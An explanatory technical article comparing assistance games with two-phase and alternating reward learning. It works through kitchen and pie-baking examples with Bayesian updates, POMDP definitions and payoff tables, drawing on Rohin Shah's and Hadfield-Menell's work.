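# Assistance Compared with Two-Phase Reward Learning

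## Two ways to act for someone whose goal is unknown

An AI system that works for a person has to learn what the person wants and act on it. Its designers can separate these two tasks or combine them. Suppose a household robot makes its owner a hot drink each morning. The owner drinks either coffee or tea, and on the first morning the robot has no information about which.

In two-phase reward learning, the robot first estimates the owner's taste by asking her questions or watching her make her own drinks for a week. It then brews whatever scores best on that estimate and does not update the estimate, whatever it sees later.

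Under assistance, the robot learns its owner's taste while it works, with no separate learning phase. It treats her taste as one more fact about the kitchen that it cannot see, like the contents of a closed cupboard, and plans for that uncertainty from the start. It can put the kettle on at once, because both drinks need hot water. It can notice which tin she takes off the shelf, ask her if it is still unsure, and only then brew. Rohin Shah, who has researched both designs, explained on the podcast TalkRL that a reward-learning system has one module that works out what the human wants and another that acts on the result, while an assistant has a single module for both.

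### States, rewards and beliefs

Comparing the designs takes a little vocabulary from decision theory, and the kitchen is enough to introduce it.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the kettle being cold, the cup empty and the owner upstairs. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as boiling water, brewing tea or waiting, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the robot does in every possible state. A *reward function* scores each state and action by how much the person values it. In this example, the drink the owner wants scores 10 and the other drink scores −2, because it has to be poured away. An *episode* is one run of the task, here one morning, and its total reward is the sum of its scores. Researchers call a problem with these parts a Markov decision process. If the robot has the reward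 function, it only needs to find the policy with the highest total reward.

Chance and ignorance make that total uncertain, so the robot has to compare *expected values*, which are averages of the possible totals, each weighted by its probability. If the owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea, brewing either one has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.

The *reward parameter*, written θ, is the unknown quantity that determines the owner's true reward function. In the kitchen, θ is either coffee or tea. In other problems, it may be a number on a scale or a long list of weights. The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over θ, which at this point assigns probability 1/2 to each drink.

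The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from evidence. For example, the owner might come downstairs and take a large mug, which coffee drinkers do nine times in ten and tea drinkers three times in ten. The robot multiplies each prior probability by the probability of that choice, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for coffee and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for tea. Dividing both by their sum, 0.60, gives new probabilities of 0.75 for coffee and 0.25 for tea. Brewing coffee now has an expected value of 7. If she had taken a small cup, the same calculation would have given tea a probability of 0.875 and brewing tea an expected value of 8.5.

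Before she comes down, the robot can work out that it will see a large mug with probability 0.6 and a small cup with probability 0.4. Waiting to see which gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 7.6, compared with 4 for brewing straight away. Waiting gives no reward by itself, but it is the better choice as long as the delay lowers the owner's reward by less than 3.6.

All of this depends on the probabilities of nine in ten and three in ten, which form a model of how the owner behaves given what she wants. If they are wrong, the robot's belief will be wrong too, and more evidence of the same kind may only make the robot more confident in it. Every method in this field needs such a model.

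If θ is treated as part of the state, the kitchen is also a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem whose state the agent cannot fully see. The robot can see the kettle and the cups but not θ, the owner's taste. A good policy then has to depend on what the robot has seen before as well as what it sees now, because the history carries evidence about θ. The robot's belief about θ can replace that history. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for a version of the problem in which person and robot both act, that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the person's policy, θ itself.

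### Why the reward comes from people

The owner could in principle write down the reward function, so that the robot would not have to infer it. But a reward function determines the best behavior in every possible circumstance, and nobody who writes one has checked them all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Other goals are hard to write down at all. On TalkRL, Shah said he would have no idea how to write a program that detects a waterfall in a rectangle of pixels, though machine learning can pick up the concept from examples. Designers therefore usually ask people about particular situations instead. People can demonstrate a task, say which of two videos shows the better attempt, or point to the moment when the system should have done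 something else. This evidence arrives in pieces and covers only some situations, so it normally leaves several values of θ possible, and a designer has to decide how the system should handle the remaining uncertainty.

### From hidden goals to assistance

Work on such assistants began with practical tasks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) modeled help with handwashing as both a fully observable and a partially observable problem, arguing that the system has to allow for each person's needs and preferences. Professional caregivers judged the resulting policies useful.

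*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the general version, which Fern and colleagues first presented in a 2007 conference paper of the same title. At the start of each episode, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can always do nothing. The assistant's objective is to maximize the person's expected total reward for the episode.

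We can picture this as a set of ordinary decision problems, one for each possible goal, that share the same states. The assistant is in one of them but cannot see which, and the person's actions are its only direct evidence. It therefore has to learn the goal during the episode, while it is helping. An assistant that waited for certainty would often find the dish already cooked. Fern and colleagues assumed that the assistant has a model of how the person acts for each goal, but not that the person acts well, and they proposed ways to learn that model quickly. In their trials with human subjects, the assistants saved users a good deal of effort.

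In this model the person is part of the environment, and the assistant only predicts what she will do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated her as a second player. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's reward function from her behavior, and found two faults with it as a way to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that learns from watching its owner that coffee is good, and adopts that reward as its own, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second fault is more fundamental. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. So they described the situation as a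 game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which both players receive the same reward but only the human knows θ.

Their smallest example is also a simple case of two-phase reward learning. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. Then the robot acts once, making either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that every value of θ is equally likely, and that the person makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and one third. It will learn nothing more before acting, so only the average of that range, one sixth, matters. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, a mixed batch is worth 50 and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the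 robot makes staples.

Now suppose the person's true θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, against 1.00 for one of each. A robot that expects her to do this concludes that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot takes her to be indifferent and makes the mixed batch, worth 50 to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed the full solution, in which she makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower end point, her total from making two staples and getting 90 from the robot, 92(1 − θ), equals her total of 51 from the mixed choice. The upper end point follows by symmetry.

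The office-supply game shows that a person who knows how the robot will use her behavior has reason to behave differently. It is weaker evidence against finishing the learning before the robot acts, because the game keeps the two phases apart and the whole gain comes from better teaching in the learning phase. The game also cannot show whether the robot would do better still if it kept learning while it worked, because the robot acts only once.

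Four years later, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* brought this matter to the foreground. Shah wrote it with nine co-authors, three of whom had also worked on the 2016 game, and the Cooperative AI workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS listed it among its best papers in December 2020. On TalkRL, Shah said that the general idea "was not novel to this paper", credited Fern and colleagues and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and said he wanted to explain why he preferred those models to the alternatives. His reason was that in those models one module both estimates the reward and plans, whereas separate modules normally do these jobs. A plan can then include steps that depend on what the system expects to learn later, as in his example of a robot that starts on a pie before it can ask which filling to use. To compare assistance with reward learning formally,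 the paper returned to treating the person as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues had.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) cites the same three works as the source of what it calls assistance games. It presents these games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI assistants on people's judgments of their outputs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the human's actions and not the fact they depend on.

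On TalkRL, Shah distinguished between how people train a system and what the trained system does, and the comparison concerns the second. Developers could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like an assistant, asking and adjusting as it goes, or one that behaves as if its learning were over. So not every argument against two-phase reward learning is an argument against training on human feedback. Shah added that the mathematics describes agents that are optimal for the problem as written and doesn't cover how to build them.

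The other qualification is that few working systems are purely two-phase. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 game, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that people collect their training data, "hit stop" and run a final test only in academic settings. In practice, data keep coming in, and developers keep adjusting the system as their goals and the world change. This still falls short of assistance, because a system that its developers update every month need not plan for the next update or act now to make it more informative. But it does mean that both kitchen robots in the comparison are idealized.

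Even so, the idealization isolates a choice that a designer has to make, which is whether a system should finish learning before it starts to act. A robot that can resolve every doubt on the first day, without any drawback, seems to have little reason to keep learning. But real owners may be asleep, at the office, or still undecided, so the designer has to consider what, if anything, the system loses by finishing its learning first.

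## Formal definitions of the two designs

Defining the two designs with as many parts in common as possible helps show what a system loses by finishing its learning before it acts. Any difference in their results must then come from the few parts that differ.

Both designs start from a decision problem without a reward. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward r received t steps from now counts as γ^t r. When γ is close to 1, the discounted total is close to the plain sum of rewards. The kitchen examples below ignore discounting.

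Both designs replace the missing reward with a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function r_θ for each θ in Θ, and a prior P(θ), which is the robot's belief before it has any evidence. In the kitchen example, Θ contains coffee and tea, each with a prior probability of 1/2. Both designs also use a model of the person, π_H, which gives the probability of each action she might take for each θ. In the kitchen robot's model, coffee drinkers take a large mug nine times in ten and tea drinkers three times in ten.

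The robot can't learn a θ that Θ leaves out, whatever evidence it sees. That θ has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior is zero too. If the owner wants cocoa but Θ covers only coffee and tea, the robot will keep dividing its belief between those two however often she reaches past both tins.

The model of the person matters just as much. On TalkRL, Shah discussed a robot that infers what people value from the state of the world, assuming that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better options more often but not always. Such a robot might observe how food moves around the world and conclude that Western countries care about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else, since foreign aid is a small part of their budgets. Shah granted that this is perhaps not what we wanted the robot to learn,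 but thought it accurately described what those countries do, as opposed to what they say.

The prior can also come from the surroundings instead of being an even split, as in Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. A room that people have lived in is already partly arranged to suit them, so an unbroken vase on a table is evidence that somebody wants it whole. But a robot that optimized the reward it inferred this way would strongly prefer to leave the room exactly as it found it, which Shah called a "status quo bias". To avoid this, he treated the inferred reward as a prior belief, which the robot can update as it interacts with the person.

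### The reward learning problem

On TalkRL, Shah said that the learning module can pass the acting module a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, and the acting module then maximizes expected reward under that distribution.

To put this into symbols, we add two items to the shared parts: a set C of choices that the person can make, and the number k of choices that the robot will see before it acts. The model of the person is now π_H(c | θ), the probability that she makes choice c if her reward parameter is θ. If her choices are independent of one another once θ is fixed, then after seeing c_1 to c_k the robot's belief is

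P(θ | c_1, …, c_k) ∝ P(θ) × π_H(c_1 | θ) × … × π_H(c_k | θ)

where ∝ means that the robot still has to divide by the sum over all θ, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A solution is a rule f that assigns a policy to every sequence of choices the robot might see. The best rule has the highest total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ, the person's choices and chance events in the world. The person's choices in the learning phase don't change the world the robot later acts in, so the robot can take each sequence separately, work out its belief about θ, and pick the policy with the highest expected reward under that belief.

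Suppose the kitchen robot watches its owner choose a mug on two mornings and then takes over. After two large mugs, its belief in coffee is 0.9, and brewing coffee has an expected reward of 8.8. After one of each, its belief in tea is 0.7, because a small cup is stronger evidence for tea than a large mug is for coffee, and brewing tea has an expected reward of 6.4. After two small cups, its belief in tea is 0.98, and brewing tea has an expected reward of 9.76. The solution is therefore to brew coffee after two large mugs and tea otherwise. The three cases have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so this rule has an expected reward of 8.32 a morning, compared with 7.6 for a robot that has seen only one mug.

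The set C can hold different kinds of evidence. If the person compares two videos, C has two members, left and right. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Shah counts as an example of reward learning, each choice is a full demonstration of the task. If the robot sees only the state in which people left a room, the evidence is that single state. Each kind of evidence needs its own π_H. A common form of the noisily rational model makes the probability of choice c proportional to e^(β r_θ(c)), where r_θ(c) is the reward of what the person chose and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random and the robot learns nothing from her.

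A two-phase robot's performance also depends on what the learning system passes to it. Suppose the cupboard also contains hot chocolate, which scores 5 with either kind of owner, and the learning system assigns probability 0.55 to the owner preferring coffee. A robot that receives only the most likely reward function brews coffee, which has an expected reward of 4.6. A robot that receives the whole distribution makes hot chocolate and gets 5. Both robots are two-phase, but the second is the fairer one to compare with assistance because its design doesn't discard the learned uncertainty.

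### Choosing questions and taking turns

In active reward learning, the robot chooses what to ask. The problem now includes a set Q of questions, and the model of the person becomes π_H(c | q, θ), the probability of answer c to question q. A solution has two parts: a rule for picking each question based on earlier answers, and the rule f that maps the full sequence of questions and answers to a policy. If Q contains only one question, the robot has no choice to make and the problem reduces to ordinary reward learning.

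If the kitchen robot can ask only one question, it could ask its owner to pick a mug, which leads to an expected reward of 7.6, or it could ask "coffee or tea?", which leads to 10 if she answers truthfully. In this form of the problem, asking a question doesn't reduce the reward, but the robot can ask at most k questions.

Some practical systems don't fit the two-phase design. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) presents a method intended to let robots adapt quickly without the resource-intensive offline retraining that existing methods often need. The robot asks a person to choose between two actions while it is operating, and it chooses what to ask and when to maximize the expected value of asking. Although the title calls this reward learning, the robot can ask during the job, so it has no learning phase that ends before the work begins.

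Alternating reward learning, which Shah and his co-authors call interactive reward learning, also spreads learning over multiple rounds. In each round i, the robot starts with a belief b_i and computes the policy that would be best if b_i never changed. It follows that policy for a while, collects new evidence, and updates its belief to b_(i+1).

The limitation comes from acting as if b_i were never going to change. On the first morning, the alternating robot believes that coffee and tea are equally likely, and under that fixed belief hot chocolate is the best drink, at 5. The acting module doesn't expect to learn anything from seeing which mug the owner takes, so it treats waiting as pure delay. The robot serves hot chocolate, notices the mug anyway, and does better the next day. A robot that planned for the update would have waited and earned 7.6 minus the penalty for the delay. Frequent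 rounds reduce the loss from decisions that the robot can revise later, but they don't make it wait for information.

### The assistance problem

Assistance includes the human in the decision problem. The human chooses actions from A_H and the robot from A_R, and the transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) depends on both actions. The set Θ and the prior P(θ) are the same as before. The reward r_θ(s, a_H, a_R) can depend on the state and both actions. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which builds on the formalism of Shah and his co-authors, simplifies this by making the reward depend only on the current state. The general version is useful when, for example, the robot's owner dislikes interruptions, because asking a question can then have a negative reward.

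The person sees θ and the robot does not. Her policy π_H(a_H | s, a_R, θ) gives the probability of each of her actions, depending on the state, on what the robot has just done and on what she wants. An assistance problem consists of this game together with one particular π_H. A solution is a robot policy π_R, which chooses each action on the basis of everything the robot has seen so far, and which maximizes

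E[ Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t) ]

Here the expectation covers θ, the starting state, the chance events in the world and the person's actions.

This expression has no number k, no rule f and no reward for having an accurate belief. The robot learns about θ only when knowing more leads to better actions later. On TalkRL, Shah called learning about θ "an instrumental action" for this reason. If both drinks scored 10 with every owner, the robot would brew one at once without learning θ.

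For a fixed π_H, the assistance problem is a POMDP. Its state is the pair (s, θ), where θ stays constant during an episode. Its transition function includes the person's behavior, so the probability of moving from s to s′ after robot action a_R is the sum, over the person's possible actions a_H, of π_H(a_H | s, a_R, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). The robot observes s and the person's actions but not θ. If the person's behavior also depends on earlier events, the state has to include those events.

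Fixing π_H is a substantial assumption, and work on the two-player version does not make it. There, a solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that do best together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers could already turn this game into a partially observable problem, but with a number of actions that grows exponentially with the size of Θ, because each action has to include a plan for what the human would do under every θ. With five human actions and ten values of θ, there are 5^10 such plans, or about 9.8 million. The paper uses the human's full information to derive a more efficient method.

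Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use another standard, which suits players who learn their policies over repeated rounds. They compare the total reward that the human and the assistant collect with a fraction α of what the best joint policy, chosen with hindsight, would have collected. They call the shortfall α-approximate assistance regret.

A fixed π_H is the natural choice for comparing assistance with reward learning. Reward learning already needs a model of how the person behaves given θ, so both designs can use the same one, and neither gets an advantage from a person who teaches better. However, a fixed π_H excludes behavior like that in the office-supply game, where the person changed what she did because she knew how the robot would interpret it.

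### Communicative and two-phase problems

Assistance allows the person to do anything at any time. Reward learning allows much less, and its limits can be expressed as two restrictions on the assistance problem.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* calls a problem communicative if the person's actions do not affect how the world changes. To match reward learning, her actions must not affect the reward directly either, so that they influence events only through the robot's response. For example, a problem is communicative if the owner can only answer the robot by phone, but not if she can also take the tea tin off the shelf, because that changes the world directly.

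A two-phase problem has a switching time. Before it, the robot's only useful actions are ones that prompt the person to reply and change nothing else. After it, the robot acts and the person sends no more information. On TalkRL, Shah agreed with the host's summary that the robot has no way to ask questions in phase two. Shah and his co-authors prove in their paper that an assistance problem that is both communicative and two-phase is equivalent to a reward learning problem.

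A problem can meet either restriction without the other. Suppose the owner is at the office all day and answers messages whenever they arrive. The problem is communicative, but it has no switching time, because the robot can ask while it works. Now suppose she makes her own drinks in the robot's kitchen for a week and then leaves the robot in charge. The problem has two phases, but it is not communicative, because her actions can change the kitchen, for example by using up the tea.

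*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* introduces the delayed specification assistance game, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also uses. The robot cannot learn about the reward before some time t. The human, whose only options are to do nothing or to state a complete reward function over states, then states the full function in a single turn. This game is communicative, but the robot has to act before it learns about the reward. Two-phase reward learning alone gives a designer no good way to describe what the robot should do while it waits.

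### Why a robot that has stopped learning can use the average reward

After the learning phase, the two-phase robot's belief b(θ) may still be spread over many reward functions. Under two conditions, the robot can replace them with their average and plan just as well.

The conditions are that no more evidence about θ will arrive and that θ does not affect how the world moves. Write h for a complete history of states and actions, (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …), and P(h | π) for the probability that policy π produces it. Together the two conditions mean that this probability is the same for every θ. The robot's expected total reward under its belief is then

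Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_t γ^t r_θ(s_t, a_t)

Because P(h | π) does not contain θ, we can move the sum over θ to the inside, next to the only term that does contain it:

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_t γ^t [ Σ_θ b(θ) r_θ(s_t, a_t) ]

The bracketed term is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, averaged over the robot's belief. If we call it r̄(s_t, a_t), the whole expression is the expected total reward of π in an ordinary decision problem with reward function r̄. This holds for every policy, so the policy that is best for r̄ is also best for the full distribution. Researchers can then use any standard method for a known reward, and the robot acts as if it were certain that r̄ was the true reward.

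The kitchen shows what such an average looks like.

| Drink | Score if she wants coffee | Score if she wants tea | Average, belief 1/2 in coffee | Average, belief 3/4 in coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| Tea | −2 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Hot chocolate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If its belief is evenly split, the robot makes hot chocolate, which is nobody's favorite. No possible owner has the average reward function, but maximizing it is still the right decision for a robot that has to choose now and will learn nothing more.

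If the robot is about to see which mug the owner takes, the proof fails at the step where we moved the sum. A history that contains a large mug is three times as likely with a coffee drinker as with a tea drinker, so P(h | π) now depends on θ. A robot that plans with the average in the fourth column expects at most 5 from any plan, while waiting and matching the drink to the mug is worth 7.6 before subtracting the penalty for the delay. The proof also fails with subtler evidence, such as the owner's face when she tastes the drink, if the robot can still act on what it sees. It fails, too, if θ affects the world directly. For example, if only coffee drinkers keep beans in the house, an attempt to brew coffee for a tea drinker produces an empty cup instead of a cup of unwanted coffee.

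Averaging also requires the scores for different values of θ to be on a common scale. Multiplying all the coffee drinker's scores by ten would not change her choices, so it may be impossible to tell from those choices alone which set of scores is right. But if the robot considered each value of θ equally likely, its average score would rise from 4 to 49 for coffee and from 5 to 27.5 for hot chocolate, so it would brew coffee instead of hot chocolate. Assistance has the same problem because it also takes an expectation over θ.

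A risk-averse planner is an exception even when both conditions hold, because it does not maximize expected reward. In the last column, where the belief in coffee is 3/4, a planner that maximizes its worst-case reward chooses hot chocolate, which never scores below 5, over coffee, which could score −2. Given only the averages, the same planner would treat coffee as a certain 7 and hot chocolate as a certain 5, and it would brew coffee. The averages omit the spread in possible rewards, so a risk-averse planner needs the whole distribution.

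### Training a system and describing what it does

All these definitions concern a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the robot has seen. They don't specify how to obtain the policy, so learning from human feedback can produce either design, as Shah's distinction between training and behavior implies.

The two designs are easy to confuse, because one early picture of how to make AI safe did not separate them. The essay *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* describes "a very naive sketch" that people had in mind before large language models. Developers would take a large database of human behavior, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward function that represents human values, and then train an AI to maximize it. This training has two phases, and the finished system acts as though its learning were over.

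But a system can also learn during an episode after its training has ended. Its parameters stay fixed while its memory of the current episode changes what it does next, just as the kitchen robot's belief changes when it sees a mug although Bayes' rule does not. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes a system that learned to do this from ordinary rewards during training. Two artificial agents, an assistant and a principal that stands in for the person, move around a grid collecting objects. Both receive +1 for each object of the target class and −1 for any other, and the assistant has to infer the target class from the principal's actions. In one experiment, the assistant's actions earned nearly all of the joint reward in an episode by the end of training, which the researchers took as a sign that it could learn the task and then finish it by itself.

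Human feedback could produce the same behavior or a different one, depending on what people judge. If raters compare single answers to an ambiguous request and always prefer a finished answer to a question, training will favor a system that guesses what the user meant. If they compare whole conversations, in which a short early question often leads to a better result, training can favor a system that asks. Both groups of raters give the same kind of feedback, a preference between two samples, and developers could fit the same kind of reward model to it.

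Shah also raised the possibility that developers would stop trying to specify the task at all. They would instead evaluate particular behaviors of the AI, and perhaps look for hypothetical behaviors to evaluate as well. A system trained this way may contain no separate list of reward parameters and nothing a programmer would recognize as a belief. The definitions can still apply to it, because a researcher can put it in a situation where asking a question is worthwhile and see whether it asks, then change the person's answer and see whether it changes its plan.

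## Mixing questions, observation and work in one plan

Shah and his co-authors illustrate the difference between the designs with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. As Shah described it on TalkRL, Alice is at the office and the robot can't talk to her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But all three pies use the same crust, so an assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to get home, ask her which filling she wants, and then add it.

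This plan mixes work on the pie with a question to Alice, and its last step depends on her answer, which the robot doesn't have when it starts. A two-phase robot can't follow this plan because it can't ask questions in its second phase. It has to get its answers before it starts on the pie.

### What the pie plan is worth

Illustrative payoffs, which don't come from Shah and his co-authors, show how much the plan gains. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want each of the three fillings. The right pie is worth 10 to her and a wrong one 0. If the robot starts the crust only after she returns, dinner is late and she loses 4. She also loses 1 for each question she answers. There is dough for only one pie, so the robot can't correct a wrong filling.

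The robot has two decisions to make, when to start the crust and whether to ask before filling it, which gives four plans:

| | Guess the filling | Ask, then fill |
|---|---|---|
| Make the crust while Alice is out | 3.3 | 9 |
| Start the crust after she returns | −0.7 | 5 |

A guess is right one time in three, so it earns 10/3, or about 3.3, on average. Waiting for Alice and asking her before any baking earns 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. Making the crust, asking and then filling earns 10 − 1 = 9. Waiting for Alice and then guessing anyway has no advantage over the other plans.

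Making the crust early adds 4 whether or not the robot asks, and asking adds about 5.7 whether or not the crust is made early. A two-phase robot can get one of these gains but not both. If it begins while Alice is out, it learns nothing in its first phase and has to guess the filling. If it waits to start until she can answer, it gets the filling right but serves dinner late. Its better option earns 5, which is 4 less than the assistant's plan.

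The robot can find its plan by working backward from the end of the evening. If the crust is ready and Alice has said "cherry", filling the pie with cherry earns 10. If the crust is ready and Alice is home but has said nothing, any filling earns 3.3 on average. Asking earns 10 − 1 = 9, because the robot can make a pie worth 10 whichever of the three answers she gives, so it should ask.

One step earlier, the crust is ready but Alice is still out. Filling the pie now earns 3.3, while waiting leads to the situation just valued at 9, so the robot should wait. At the start, making the crust is also worth 9, while leaving the kitchen untouched until Alice returns is worth 5. The solution is a policy with three branches, one for each answer Alice could give, and the robot doesn't need a separate reward for finding out what she likes.

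This backward calculation solves the pie problem as a POMDP. The robot can have only four beliefs (an even split across the three fillings, or certainty about one of them), so a person can do the calculation by hand. In larger problems, the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly.

The plan also depends on the robot's forecast of what Alice will do. Suppose she may stay out all evening, and let p be the probability that she comes home in time to answer. If she doesn't, the robot can still guess at the last minute and earn 3.3, so with the payoffs above it loses nothing by holding back the filling. If the crust dries out while it waits, and this lowers the payoff by 1, waiting earns 9p + 3.3(1 − p) − 1. That is more than the 3.3 from guessing at once when p is above about 0.18. A robot that underestimated p badly enough would fill the pie too soon, even if it planned correctly from that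 estimate.

Researchers now test language models on household tasks that are similarly underspecified. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how well agents follow a user's preferences across household tasks by asking questions, and proposes a method for training large language models to ask them.

### Why alternating reward learning fills the pie too early

Alternating reward learning is a simple proposed fix for two-phase learning that lets the robot return to learning after it has done some work. Shah said on TalkRL that people often suggested it to him and his co-authors, and that they included it to show why it doesn't work. In his example, the robot switches between learning and acting every ten steps.

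In the pie problem, the first learning phase produces nothing because Alice is out, so the learning module passes on an equal probability for each of the three fillings. The acting module then computes the best policy as if those probabilities were permanent. Making the crust early still looks good because it avoids the loss of 4. But the plan goes wrong on the filling, because apple earns 3.3 whether it goes in now or after Alice is home, so the robot has no reason to wait.

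With exactly these payoffs, filling now and filling later have equal value for the acting module, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. Almost any reason to finish sooner would make it fill now. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a pie that is ready one step later is worth 1 percent less, so the robot fills it at once. When Alice walks in, the next learning phase can question her, but the dough is already used. The robot earns 3.3 on average, or 2.3 if its learning module asks her anyway. It would have earned 5 by waiting for her at the start instead of alternating between learning and acting.

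The alternating robot's belief is correct at every moment, but its acting module treats that belief as permanent, which leaves out the possibility of choosing a different filling after each of Alice's answers. Averaged over her three possible answers, the robot's belief after asking is one third for each filling, exactly as before, because a robot that uses Bayes' rule can't expect its belief to move in any particular direction. However, the robot chooses the filling after it hears the answer. The best filling under the average belief earns 3.3, compared with 10 for the best filling under each of the three beliefs the robot could end up with.

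### Learning from what the person is already doing

The robot can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's second kitchen example on TalkRL, the human is at home and busy. The robot begins with an obvious chore, putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile, the human starts collecting ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

Suppose Alice is making either a pie or a soup, with equal probability. Clearing the dishes is worth 1 to her either way. Fetching the pie tin is worth 3 if she is making a pie and −2 if she is making soup, because it gets in her way. At first, fetching the tin has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, less than the 1 for clearing the dishes, so the robot does the dishes. Then Alice takes the flour. Suppose eight in ten pie makers do this first, against two in ten soup makers, who use it as a thickener.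 The robot's belief in pie rises to 0.8, and fetching the tin is now worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, so the robot leaves the dishes and gets the tin. With these payoffs, it should switch as soon as its belief in pie passes 0.6.

Like the crust, the dishes are work that Alice wants done whatever θ turns out to be, so the robot can start on them while it is still uncertain. Here, though, the robot's evidence comes from Alice taking the flour because she needs it, so she gives up no time to inform the robot. Her action also moves the flour, so this problem is not communicative, and the first phase of reward learning cannot include it. Fern and colleagues formalized this kind of help.

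Predicting what Alice will do next doesn't tell the robot how to help her. A robot that only predicted her actions would reach for the flour when she did. *AssistanceZero* makes this criticism of autocomplete assistants such as Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and argues that an assistant should complement the user's actions, not just predict or replace them. In the kitchen, the robot has to work out from the flour that Alice will soon need a tin, and fetch it while she is doing something else.

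Timing matters too, since the tin is worth 3 only until Alice fetches it herself. In a thesis on assistive robots, Newman (2024) lists the relative timing of the robot's and the person's actions among the main components of the problem, along with the people involved and the space they share. Newman argues that robots can give personalized help during a task by observing people's natural, goal-directed behavior.

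In some experiments, the person and the assistant act at the same time. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, for example, each agent can move one step in any of four directions or stay put, and the assistant has to decide what to do while the principal, who knows the target, is still revealing it. Another experiment in the paper hides more of the situation from the assistant to test whether it will act to gather information. Similarly, a kitchen robot that can't see the counter from the sink might put away the plates whose cupboard is next to Alice, because from there it can see what she takes out.

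### Complete demonstrations help only next time

Reward learning can also use observation, but the robot observes in one episode and acts in another. In inverse reinforcement learning, Shah said, a person usually demonstrates the task by operating the robot by remote control, then takes no part when the robot attempts it. In his example, the robot first watches someone make a whole cake and helps the next time. An assistant can learn and help during the first cake if it already understands enough about how the world works and what the person is likely to want.

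The delay is a problem if Alice's goal changes from day to day. Suppose each evening she makes pie or soup with equal probability, whatever she made the evening before. A robot that watches her make a pie on Monday learns only what she wanted that day. On Tuesday it again gives pie and soup equal probability, and only evidence from Tuesday can change that.

Monday's demonstration is still useful because it shows how Alice makes a pie. The robot needs such information to estimate that eight in ten pie makers take the flour first. Earlier demonstrations can supply the model of the person, π_H, while her actions this evening supply the evidence about θ. An assistant that had never seen anybody cook wouldn't know what to conclude when Alice takes the flour.

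Demonstrations also take effort to give. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that designers often collect them before training, when people know least about what the agent needs to be shown. Someone watching the robot work can see what it has misunderstood and respond.

Some jobs can't be demonstrated in advance. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) gives the example of an architect who designs each house for different clients. The architect knows how to design houses in general but has never solved this particular problem, and can't fully describe what would make a good solution. The assistant has to infer the goal during the same episode in which it helps with the design.

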